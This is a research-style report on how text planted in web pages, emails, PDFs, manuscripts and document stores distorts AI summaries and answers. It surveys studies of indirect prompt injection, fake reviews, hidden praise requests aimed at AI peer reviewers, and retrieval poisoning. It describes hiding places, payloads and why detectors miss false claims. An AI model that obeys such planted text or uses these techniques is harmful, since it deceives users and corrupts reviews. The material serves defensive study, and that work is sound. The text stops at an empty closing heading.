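# Planted text that distorts AI summaries and answers without triggering an action

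## What it means to distort an answer without hijacking an action

AI assistants answer many questions by reading text that other people wrote, such as web pages, reviews, forum threads and incoming mail. Anyone who can write in those places can try to influence the assistant. Much of the security research concerns text that makes an assistant do something its user never asked for, such as forwarding private mail. Planted text can also make the assistant's answer false, slanted or incomplete without triggering any other action.

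In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI-generated answer falsely reported that President Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President J.D. Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) gives two causes. Members of a Reddit group, r/poisonai, had made a running joke of Vance's death from rabies, hoping that AI models would pick it up, and DuckDuckGo's tool then combined material from several sources into a bigger story. According to *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026), the users meant it as sabotage to draw attention to the problems of AI. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026), which calls it r/poison. DuckDuckGo's tool searched, read and wrote as it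 does for any other question, without sending a message or buying anything.

### How a stranger's text gets into the answer

A language model on its own answers from what it absorbed in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages from a document store or the web and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. AI search is the consumer version, which searches the web and returns a written answer with cited sources. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, listed the parts of an early example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, although its full details were not public. One component turned the conversation into search queries, a search engine ran them, another component wrote the answer, and a last one attached the citations.

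When a traveller asks for a taxi driver in a town she does not know, the system turns her question into search terms. A retriever then scores the available pages against those terms, either by shared words (BM25 is a common method) or by closeness of meaning (as "dense" retrievers do). The system ranks the pages and keeps a handful. Sometimes a language model picks the pages. In a test prompt from *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), a model has to choose the single best of four candidate pages to ground an answer. The system then puts the company's rules, the traveller's question and the text of the chosen pages into one input, and the answering model uses it to write a recommendation. The amount of fetched text varies a lot. *The Injection Paradox* (2026), a study of product recommendations, put all 40 documents of its collection into one input and asked for the two best wireless earbuds.

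A deep-research agent repeats this loop, running many searches for one question to write a long cited report. Other products skip most of the loop. An AI browser reads the page the user has open, and an email assistant reads incoming email, so the stranger's text can reach them without ranking in search results.

The planter needs no access to the search system or the model. They add the text to a page before anybody asks the question, which is easiest on pages that ordinary users can edit or add to, like a Wikipedia article or a Reddit thread. The text then reaches the model only if it gets through search, ranking and selection. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how much those stages matter. They put fake reviews promoting an invented firm on two pages, about a fifth of a small collection, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answer from the top one,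 three or five pages. When BM25 retrieved the pages, the model recommended the invented firm on 30% to 57% of queries. With a dense retriever, the range was 1% to 31%, because that retriever fetched a planted page for most queries only when it could return five pages.

Planted text that gets through can also affect earlier stages, such as search. Greshake and colleagues planted one instruction that made Bing Chat corrupt its own search terms before searching, and another that told it to give no answers from The New York Times. The chatbot ran further searches to support the ban. In one session it claimed that the newspaper had lost its credibility, and cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim.

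Planted instructions work because a language model receives its rules, the user's question and any fetched pages as a single run of text. Developers do mark the boundaries. The prompt in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* puts a line before and after each web page, warns that the pages are untrusted, and tells the model to treat any instructions inside them as content. But the warning and the boundary lines are also text, and the planted text sits inside the boundary, straight after the genuine article. Whether the model treats the planted text as material to weigh or as an order to follow depends on its training, because nothing in its architecture enforces the difference. Greshake and colleagues concluded that "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled", and compared reading untrusted pages to running arbitrary code. They named the attack indirect prompt injection, which means placing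 instructions to a model in content it reads while working for someone else.

### Two effects and two forms

In content contamination, planted text changes only what the system tells its user, as happened with the rabies answer. This differs from action hijacking, where planted text makes the system do something, such as send a message, call a tool or make a purchase.

The form of planted text does not determine its effect. Planted text can be an instruction, which tells the model what to do or say, or a claim, which only asserts something. Either one can hijack an action or contaminate an answer.

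| | Effect: an action | Effect: the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted instruction** | In a test by Greshake and colleagues, an email orders an assistant to pass it on to the user's contacts, and the assistant sends it. | Text hidden in a web page orders Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize, again in a test by Greshake and colleagues. |
| **Planted claim** | A fake review invents a safety hazard at rival firms, as in the tests by Zendel and colleagues, and an agent with the power to book chooses the planter's firm. | Reddit users post that Vance died of rabies, and AI search repeats and enlarges the story, as Dellinger reported. |

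The lower left cell is the least familiar, and the evidence for it needs a qualification. Zendel and colleagues wrote 500 traveller's questions about ten kinds of service, among them scuba centres and jeep tours, and gave the models a page of reviews, a quarter of them fake. The fake reviews contained no instructions. They described a hazard at the established firms, such as a lapsed certification, and recommended an invented firm. Models chose the invented firm on 60.4% of queries, compared with 66.0% when planted instructions replaced the fake reviews and 0.7% with nothing planted. In most of the successful attacks, the model ruled out the real firms as unsafe. The tests covered only the choice of firm, and no agent paid for a booking. The step from choice to purchase is therefore an inference, though a short one for any agent that books what it has chosen.

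### Why a claim gives the model nothing to refuse

An instruction on a web page does not come from the model's user, which gives the model a reason to ignore it, however sensible it is. Developers train models to distinguish users' instructions from those on web pages, and sell detectors that look for commands. The training can even make planted instructions backfire. *The Injection Paradox* reports that planted orders to recommend a brand can push the brand down in some safety-trained models. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), another study of recommendations, compared planted claims with planted instructions in the same visible spot on a page. Claims averaged 0.96 on its measure of how far the target product moved, and instructions 0.21, though with only 12 trials of each. Zendel and colleagues found the two about equally effective on other models and with other wording, so the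 evidence does not establish that claims work better in general, but claims can distort an answer without working better than instructions.

An assistant can't simply ignore the claims in a page, because it fetches pages to find out what they assert, and a false assertion has the same grammar as a true one. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on a memory system, which stores facts from past sessions for an assistant to look up later. The planted entries were ordinary false sentences, produced in a single pass with no tuning, such as one giving a user 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The system screened every entry before storing it. The screen caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious-looking words, but it rejected none of the 360 false entries. Karunanidhi argues that improving this type of screen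 wouldn't help. The only error in the playlist entry is the number, and if the screen already had the right number, the memory would be unnecessary.

Commercial detectors also catch planted instructions more often than planted false claims. Zendel and colleagues ran their texts through two such detectors. ProtectAI's flagged 46% of the planted instructions and none of the reviews with an invented hazard. Lakera's flagged 84% and 22%, along with 8% of the genuine reviews. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tools that help investigators examine seized devices, attributes the gap to how such defences work. One detector, DataSentinel, adds its own instruction and checks whether the incoming text overrides it, so it has nothing to detect when the text contains no instructions.

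Karunanidhi's experiments suggest that a model that rejected whatever strangers assert would also lose true information. The memory system could rank entries from untrusted channels lower, and a strong enough penalty held off the false entries. Karunanidhi then built a test in which the true evidence also arrived through untrusted channels. The ranking excluded all of that evidence for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. AI search is always in that position because nearly everything it reads comes from strangers.

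A model can doubt a claim even when it has no grounds to refuse it. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments asserted that code had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. Those models could check the code, whereas a model that reads about a scuba centre's lapsed certificate can check only other pages. Models also differ in how readily they accept such claims. The invented hazards worked on 86.5% of queries with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and on 22.5% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

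### Hard cases

If a false review leads a shopping agent to buy the wrong kettle, the definitions above class this as action hijacking because the system made a purchase, even though the review contained no command and the agent's only mistake was about a fact. If the agent had shown its choice and waited for approval, the same review would have produced content contamination. The same text can therefore have either effect, depending on the agent's permissions. Breitinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion about forensic tools, where planted text can only corrupt a read-only model's conclusions, while a model that can write files or use the network can also act on the investigator's computer. In their demonstrations, text on a seized device changed a reported conclusion, wrote files to the analyst's workstation and set off outbound network traffic.

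This also means that evidence about contaminated answers carries over to agents as companies give them more powers. Zendel and colleagues asked four browser assistants, 20 times each, for a recommendation from a live page with planted reviews for an invented firm. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant named the firm every time, Perplexity's Comet in 60% of trials and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. These assistants could only make a recommendation, so the reviews contaminated an answer. If the assistants also had a payment card and standing permission to book, the same reviews could lead them to book the invented firm.

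A note in an assistant's memory is harder to classify because it is saved at one time and affects answers at another. If a web page tells the assistant to save a note praising some company, or a link opens the assistant with that request already typed in, saving the note is an action, because the system used a tool on a stranger's instructions. When the note slants the assistant's advice a week later, that is content contamination. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated both steps in a test application. It stored part of a planted instruction, behaved normally after a reset, and came back under the instruction's control once the user asked it to read the last conversation. Some assistants automatically store what they read, so an attacker can add a false statement to their memory without hijacking an action. Karunanidhi found that false entries making up 1.2% of the store cut accuracy on a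 standard memory test from 85% to 30%.

Only part of that loss came from the model repeating the false answers. Planted entries can also crowd out the true ones, leaving a summary that omits a fact even though every sentence in it may be true. Greshake and colleagues instructed Bing Chat to avoid The New York Times and then asked for a summary of US headlines. The newspaper appeared among the links but was missing from the text. That is content contamination by the definition, since the answer the user received had changed. Such a distortion is hard to notice because all summaries omit nearly everything. An omission counts as a distortion only by comparison with the answer the system would otherwise have given, which is hard to determine.

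An old joke that AI search repeats as advice also falls outside the definition, because it was written for forum readers who would get it, not planted to mislead. The user is still misled as badly as by planted text. *AI Agent Traps*, a taxonomy from Google DeepMind by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, similarly distinguishes active traps from content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations. The distinction is not always sharp. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, turned up in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The people behind those sites certainly meant to deceive shoppers, but it is unclear whether they had chatbots in mind.

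Honest marketing is an even harder case. A firm writes a clear and truthful page about its product and hopes that assistants will quote it. Writing and placing web content so that AI answers mention or cite it is called generative engine optimization (GEO). Such a page changes the answer, as its writer intended. Taken literally, the definition of contamination would cover this page and even a well-meant encyclopedia article. Franklin and colleagues give a similarly broad example of a trap, superlatives that sound like neutral description and are placed to tilt a model's summary, which would make much of the commercial web a trap.

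It seems better to use a narrower test of whether the planted text led to an answer that the evidence supports less well than the answer the model would have given without it. A true page about a good product passes, while an advertisement that the reader cannot recognise as one fails, even if it contains no false statement. Nobody could classify much of the text between these cases just by reading it. Zendel and colleagues also tried fake reviews that mentioned no hazard and only compared concrete qualities of the service, in favour of the invented firm. Five of the six models followed these reviews on between 73% and 88% of queries. The fault in the reviews was that no customer had written them, since a satisfied customer might have used the same words.

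The planter's intent determines whether text counts as planted, and it matters to anyone assigning blame, but it does not affect the size of the effect, because the model receives only the text. The Reddit group wanted to embarrass AI companies, while shady sellers want money. Landymore recounts that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a champion hot-dog eater, a title he had invented to prove a point. The text does not contain these motives, so a defence cannot rely on telling them apart, and an experimenter can measure how far an answer moved without knowing them.

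### Earlier maps of the same ground

Early research on prompt injection already counted distorted answers among its harms. According to Breitinger and colleagues, Perez and Ribeiro published the first academic study of prompt injection in 2022, covering attacks in which the user types the hostile text. A year later, Greshake and colleagues studied hostile text planted in documents the AI reads and named six kinds of harm: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, loss of availability and "manipulated content". The last category included wrong summaries, biased answers, blocked sources, disinformation, undisclosed advertising and defamation, and they demonstrated all of these except defamation on Bing Chat. To produce biased answers, they planted text that described a conservative or a liberal person and told the chatbot to agree with such a user. The text named no topics, but the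 chatbot took matching positions on several political questions.

The researchers published example outputs from these demonstrations but left measuring success rates to later work. To avoid planting anything in public, they hid their instructions in web pages on their own computers and opened them beside Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser. All the demonstrations used instructions. Planted claims come up only in the closing discussion, where the researchers remark that malicious actors could flood the internet with disinformation to dominate chatbots' summaries. They add that a supervising model that never reads the retrieved text might catch some scams but might well miss disinformation.

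*AI Agent Traps* instead divides the field by the part of the agent that a trap targets. Its six categories fit the grid of form and effect roughly as follows.

| Category of trap | Part it targets | Usual form | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hidden instruction | Either |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording and claims, sometimes disguised instructions | Mostly the answer |
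| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements, dormant records, corrupted examples | Either |
| Behavioural control | Action | Instruction | Action |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Often a claim or a market signal | Action |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Either | An answer that leads a person to act |

Content contamination has no category of its own in Franklin and colleagues' scheme, but it appears in four of the six. A hidden instruction to summarise a page as a glowing review counts as a trap for perception, because the text is invisible to people, while a false statement in a document store counts as a trap for memory, though both only change an answer. A fabricated financial report that sets off a wave of selling among trading agents is a systemic trap, and on the grid it is a claim that causes actions. Franklin and colleagues say that their categories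 can overlap, and that the systemic and human-in-the-loop ones are still largely theoretical. Their scheme suits an engineer who has to decide which component to harden. It is less useful for predicting whether a filter will detect an attack, because that depends more on the form of the text than on its target.

Breitinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between altering what the evidence says and embedding an instruction that acts on the reader. Altered evidence can mislead both people and models, but only a model will obey the instruction. The difference matters when a user distrusts an AI answer and opens the cited page to check it. If the page carried a hidden instruction, the user finds an ordinary-looking article that does not match the answer, which is at least a clue, whereas a false claim in the visible text seems to confirm what the assistant wrote.

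## Experiments with instructions hidden in documents to be summarised

A page with a hidden instruction looks ordinary because the person reading it and the model summarising it receive different text. A browser displays a web page from a source file, which also contains programmers' comments, a description for search engines, labels that screen readers speak aloud, and styling rules that can shrink words to nothing or make them transparent. The person sees only the displayed page, but a summariser may receive the whole source file, or text that a program extracted from it, and both can contain words that never appear on the screen. Emails often use the same markup.

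A PDF also stores characters separately from their appearance, so a program can extract white or microscopic letters that a reader is unlikely to notice. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) altered a font, which maps each character code to a drawn shape. They changed the mapping so that a person saw a copyright notice where a program extracted an instruction.

Exposure, the share of runs in which the planted text reaches the model, can be 0% or 100% depending on how software reads the file, a step the user never sees. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested several common tools on a paper with white text and tiny text above its title. ChatGPT's website and the programming library PyMuPDF picked up both. Google's Gemini website picked up neither, apparently because it reads a picture of each page. The text-recognition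 tool Mistral OCR picked up both when given the PDF and neither when given an image.

### Web pages with hidden markup

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 141 pairs of web pages, including blogs, news articles, product listings and privacy policies. One page in each pair was clean, and the other had an instruction hidden in one of eight places, picked at random. They put the pages online, loaded them in an automated browser, and asked two models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT, for a one-paragraph summary of each page. The hidden text always reached the models because they received both the visible text and the full source file, which is more than many products pass on.

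The researchers then compared the summary from each clean run with the one from the matching poisoned run, meaning the run with the planted text. They did this in three ways:

- ROUGE-L measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words and the summaries have *m* and *n* words, the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), which is 1 for identical texts.
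- SBERT measures similarity of meaning. It turns each summary into a list of numbers, treated as a direction in space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.
- For the third measure, they inspected the poisoned summaries by hand and judged whether the instruction had changed the answer as intended.

By the hand count, the instruction worked on 41 of 140 pages with Llama 4 Scout (29.3%) and 22 of 140 with Gemma (15.7%). It worked in only four of the eight hiding places.

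| Hiding place | Successes, Llama 4 Scout | Successes, Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Description for search engines | 17 | 6 |
| Programmer's comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Script that never runs | 2 | 0 |
| The other four, including image descriptions | 0 | 0 |

The headline rates are averages across hiding places, and only some of those places worked. If the random choice spread the pages evenly, each hiding place was used in 17 or 18 pages, and Llama 4 Scout followed nearly every instruction in the description for search engines. A developer who strips out descriptions and comments before calling the model would get a very different rate.

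The 29% is a rate of following hidden instructions, not of deceiving readers. In the one example that Verma and Yadav print, the model followed an instruction to write like a pirate, which would not deceive a reader. They report that some of the other summaries misrepresented facts, but they do not count these separately.

### What a similarity score can miss

The two models had almost the same average scores, 0.698 and 0.695 for meaning and 0.30 and 0.33 for word overlap, although one followed the instructions nearly twice as often as the other. Most of the difference between summaries must therefore have been ordinary rewording. Llama 4 Scout's word overlap averaged at most 0.43 across the 99 pairs where the instruction failed. That is the average needed to produce its overall score of 0.30 if the summaries from all 41 successful instructions had no words in common with the clean ones.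 Verma and Yadav did not report a comparison between two clean summaries of the same page, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the planted text.

A small but important change causes the opposite problem. If a 40-word summary of an invoice gets only the amount wrong, the longest sequence it shares with the correct summary is 39 words, and ROUGE-L is 0.975. A meaning score will usually stay high too, since both texts are about the same invoice.

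Keuper found something similar in AI-written reviews of scientific papers. Planted praise raised the share of papers that Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended for acceptance from 94% to 100%, and planted condemnation lowered it to 0%. Yet across the models, the part of the review that summarised the paper hardly changed, according to a similarity measure. The recommendation was in another part, so anyone who scored only the summaries would have concluded that the planted text had almost no effect.

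Given a clean baseline, similarity scores can show that planted text changed the wording or subject of many answers, but not whether the change affected the one fact the reader needed. To find that out, the experimenter has to name the fact in advance and look for it. Verma and Yadav concluded that hand checking was necessary.

### One email and seven document services

A test by Forcepoint, a company that sells email security, named its facts in advance. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, published in August 2026, Gibney describes a Microsoft Outlook add-in that joined an email's headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a bare request for a summary. The recipient saw 537 characters, but the model received 1,009 because the email also contained an invisible passage with a different amount and date. The passage presented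 the visible message as an outdated draft and told the model not to mention it.

In all ten clean runs, the summary gave the real deadline and the name of the person in the message. In all ten poisoned runs, it left both out and gave the false date and a sum of €46,200, more than five times the real amount. None of these ten summaries contained any sign of a contradiction.

A vendor ran this test on one unguarded pipeline, which Gibney calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The vendor used one message and set randomness to zero, so the ten runs mostly confirm a single result. The test also didn't separate the effect of invisible text from that of instructions. It does show that a summary can be fluent, wrong on a point that costs money, and without any sign of tampering.

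The planted text can be visible. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, typed a single instruction in plain words into the middle of otherwise harmless Word documents. They uploaded the documents to seven AI services through their ordinary websites and asked for a summary. The four instructions they tested told the service to refuse with a fake error message, reply with an unrelated sentence, send the user to another website, or describe the document as outdated and mostly useless.

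Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT 4o followed none. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the last two and Perplexity only the last, so the slanted description worked on five of the seven services, more than any other instruction. One possible reason is that it hardly conflicts with the user's request, since the service still produces a summary. It is also the hardest of the four to notice. A user who asks for a summary and gets a remark about the weather knows something went wrong, but a harsh opinion of the document looks like the model's own judgement.

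In another test, an instruction got Grok 3 to put a password from earlier in the conversation into a link in its answer. This is about as close to action hijacking as an answer can get, but it is still content contamination under this report's definitions because nothing leaves the conversation until the user clicks the link.

Lian and colleagues recorded each result as a pass or a fail without giving the number of attempts. Kimi's answers varied between identical tests, so a service that passed might have failed on another try. The results show that the weakness was common in mid-2025 and that some services already resisted simple versions of it, but not how often each service failed.

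### Requests for praise in scientific papers

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers have a chatbot write the review, often against the rules. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their manuscripts. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for more and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv, with the instructions in white or microscopic text. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review to follow, with strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to admit.

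Lin found none on four other preprint servers, but treats 18 as a minimum. Authors could put the text in the version they send for review, which the public doesn't see, and delete it before posting the paper.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin answers that a trap needs only a neutral instruction, such as one to review a completely different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. The instructions in the 18 papers consistently asked for favourable treatment, so Lin's objection seems right to me.

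Tests of whether such requests work have given very different results. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested wording from one of the preprints on GPT-4o, using two papers rejected by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Over five runs per paper without the planted text and five with it, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. The ratings were already so high that they had little room to rise. In a larger test on 26 rejected papers, instructions that the researchers designed themselves generally succeeded.

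Keuper found the same ceiling effect when testing ten models on 1,000 ICLR submissions. With nothing planted, six of the models gave acceptable ratings to at least 85% of papers, whereas 43% of human reviewers' ratings were acceptable. Negative instructions therefore showed the effect of planted text more clearly than positive ones, and they cut acceptance to 0% for five models. Three other models' ratings hardly changed with either type of instruction, but these models also gave scores that don't exist on the form in more than half of their reviews. They may have seemed resistant only because they were bad at following any instructions.

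In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested wording from each of Lin's four types on 100 ICLR papers, with three reviews per version. The table gives the average ratings out of 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

| Model | Nothing planted | Positive review | Acceptance | Both | Dictated outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 7.07 | 8.94 | 7.71 |
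| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 7.99 | 9.86 | 8.45 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.55 | 5.93 | 6.97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 6.96 | 9.61 | 9.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.17 | 7.84 | 7.19 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would have appeared immune in a test with only the first wording. GPT-5's scores changed most with the only two wordings that did not tell it to disregard earlier instructions. OpenAI may have trained the model to resist that familiar order, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They also had a second copy of each reviewing model rewrite the planted text based on the latest review, for up to three rounds. This brought the scores given by Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Chat close to a perfect 10, while GPT-5's reached only about 7.

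The May 2026 test by Li and colleagues covers newer models. They planted one request for a positive review in 898 papers, using the altered font, and counted only papers that a model had rated below 8 without the request. Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76% of these papers, GPT-5.4 for 9.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for between 9% and 13%, depending on the conference.

The same request raised GPT-4o mini's scores for 96% of papers from one conference and 26% from another. With ICLR 2023 papers, moving the request from the beginning to the end increased the share of scores that Gemini 3 Flash raised from 73% to 91%. Some of the percentages are based on few papers, because Gemini 3 Flash had already given an 8 or more to about 87% of the ICLR 2025 sample, which left around 40 papers to count.

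### Conference rules and the organisers' own hidden text

*Publication Ethics*, the rules of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has classed hidden requests for favourable reviews as scientific misconduct since July 2025. The organisers reject the excuse that reviewers weren't allowed to use AI, and compare a hidden request to offering a bribe to someone who isn't supposed to take one. They had found a handful of cases among that year's accepted papers but didn't revoke the acceptances because the conference was about a week away.

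The rules for 2026 are stricter. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, one planted instruction can get all of an author's submissions rejected, even if the co-authors knew nothing about it. ICLR treats a hidden request as attempted collusion, and also holds the reviewer responsible if the request produces a positive AI-written review. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook also prohibits such attempts.

ICML permits hidden text that only detects AI-written reviews, and its organisers used this method in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they hid an instruction in every submission to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The phrases were distinctive enough to trace. Among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, the organisers found 795 reviews containing the phrases, about 1% of all reviews, and they rejected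 497 papers as a penalty. The success rate can't be calculated from these numbers because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being detected. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, however, most frontier models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

NeurIPS did something similar, and some reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden text after converting a paper to Word. He initially flagged and rejected the paper, thinking its authors had planted the text, but withdrew the flag when he found the same thing in a second paper.

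### Why the rates do not carry over

Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the false amount in all ten of Gibney's runs, but raised its score for only about one paper in ten in the test by Li and colleagues. The task, the surrounding prompt and the planted text all differed between the two tests. ICML's figure of over 80% also suggests that such differences matter. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the models they tried, so the comparison with GPT-5.4 is loose. Still, a model that resists a blunt request for praise may follow a harmless-looking request to use a certain phrase.

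Newer models are not reliably safer. Li and colleagues found that hidden instructions raised 68% of scores with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but only 9.5% with its newer GPT-5.4. Google's models barely changed, from 77% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 76% with Gemini 3 Flash. The 29% and 16% that Verma and Yadav measured on two older open models are therefore a poor guide to current products, which could be more or less vulnerable.

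The rest of the system can matter as much as the model. Reading pages as images keeps out white text, but not visible instructions like those Lian and colleagues used. Some systems first run a detector for instructions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on 50 rejected papers with planted instructions. One system's scores changed little, possibly because its final reviewer was a second model that never received the planted text.

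Low success rates also call for caution, because most of these experiments used fixed wording, while a real attacker can keep revising it. Instructions collected from live web pages, as in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), are a better guide to what people plant.

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without planting any instruction. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewording only the abstract, without changing the science, substantially improved AI-written reviews, even when whoever reworded it did not know which model would review the paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview, cites another experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their scores by 0.45 points on average. A filter for hidden text or commands would not detect this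 kind of rewriting.

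## Experiments with false or one-sided passages planted in a document store

A false sentence with no command in it can distort an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then relies on it over the other text it was given and what it learned in training. Researchers test both steps by adding passages to the document store that a RAG system searches, a method called retrieval poisoning. They then compare the answers with and without those passages.

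### Two conditions for a planted passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out a design that later experiments build on. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few passages to the store. The attack succeeds if the system gives that answer when asked the question. The attacker cannot read the store or query the model.

Write *Q* for the question, *R* for the chosen answer, *D* for the store and Γ for the set of planted passages. The retriever scores every passage in the combined store *D* ∪ Γ by its similarity to *Q* and returns the top *k*. Call that set *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ). A planted passage *P* has to meet two conditions:

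- **Retrieval condition:** *P* ∈ *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ). The retriever returns the planted passage among its top *k*.
- **Generation condition:** LLM(*Q*; *P*) = *R*. The model gives the chosen answer when *P* is the only passage it reads.

The retrieval condition concerns exposure. The generation condition only approximates uptake, the share of exposed runs in which the planted content appears in the answer, because in real use the model reads *P* alongside other passages and may answer differently.

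The conditions for being retrieved and for conveying the false answer can conflict. A retriever will readily fetch a copy of the question because it matches the question exactly, but the copy contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one to attract the retriever and one, written by GPT-4, to assert the false answer. They tested the parts separately on 100 questions, with a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They planted five passages for each question, and the retriever returned five passages per question.

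| What each planted passage contained | Planted share of the five fetched passages | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The headline figure of 97% comes from tests with Google's PaLM 2. The other seven models, including GPT-4, gave the false answer on 88% to 97% of questions. These results showed in 2024 that five passages could control an answer drawn from a store of millions. They are a poor guide to current products, partly because the models are several generations old and the set-up favoured the attacker. Nearly everything the model read was planted, and the prompt told it to answer from the passages, or to say that it didn't know if they held no answer.

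Another test varied how many of the five fetched passages were planted. PaLM 2 gave the false answer on 48% of questions with one planted passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Genuine passages therefore reduced the attack's success. On another question set, HotpotQA, the system fetched 50 passages for each question, and the five planted ones still produced the false answer 41% of the time.

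The scoring also slightly overstated how often the attack worked, because it counted any answer that contained the false name or number. In one counted answer, GPT-4 attributed the false fact to "an alternate universe" and then gave the real one. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

The attacker doesn't need to guess the user's exact words, since the planted passages still worked 87% of the time after GPT-4 rephrased the questions. Out of 1,000 unrelated questions, the system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3%, and none of its answers changed, so an owner who spot-checked the system would probably notice nothing.

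### Who can write to the store

Zou and colleagues put their passages straight into the database, so their success rates apply only once an attacker has got text in. They suggested that an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia, by publishing fake news or a website that the database's owner later collects, or by working inside the company that owns the database. They cited an estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Their Wikipedia test used a saved copy from 2018.

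Later researchers assumed the attacker had either more or less access than this. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), an attack that shifts the opinions in an answer, requires the attacker to rewrite documents already in the store. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, returned to an attacker who only adds new passages, by posting text on open sites and waiting for the system to collect it.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did not assume an attacker. They treated misleading documents as something a deep-research agent may come across on the web, and simulated this by inserting documents into the agent's search results. This is closer to how AI search works, where the store is effectively the whole web and anyone who can publish a page can write to it. A planter must then get a real search engine to return the page, and none of these experiments measured how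 often that would happen. Retrieval is not guaranteed, since Zendel and colleagues' dense retriever often missed their planted pages even in a small collection.

### When a passage overrides what the model knows

A model that has read a passage can answer from the passage or from its training, and researchers call a clash between the two a knowledge conflict. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier studies of short questions and fact-checking, including *ClashEval* by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), found that false passages can override what a model learned in training.

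Planted passages do not always change a model's answer. Zou and colleagues examined cases where their attack failed. In one, GPT-4 read both a false passage and a genuine one and correctly named the author of the carol "What Child Is This?" In another, every fetched passage was planted, but one mentioned the usual name of a chemical ion before giving it a false new name. GPT-3.5 answered with the usual name, which it may also have recognised from its training.

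#### False documents in research reports

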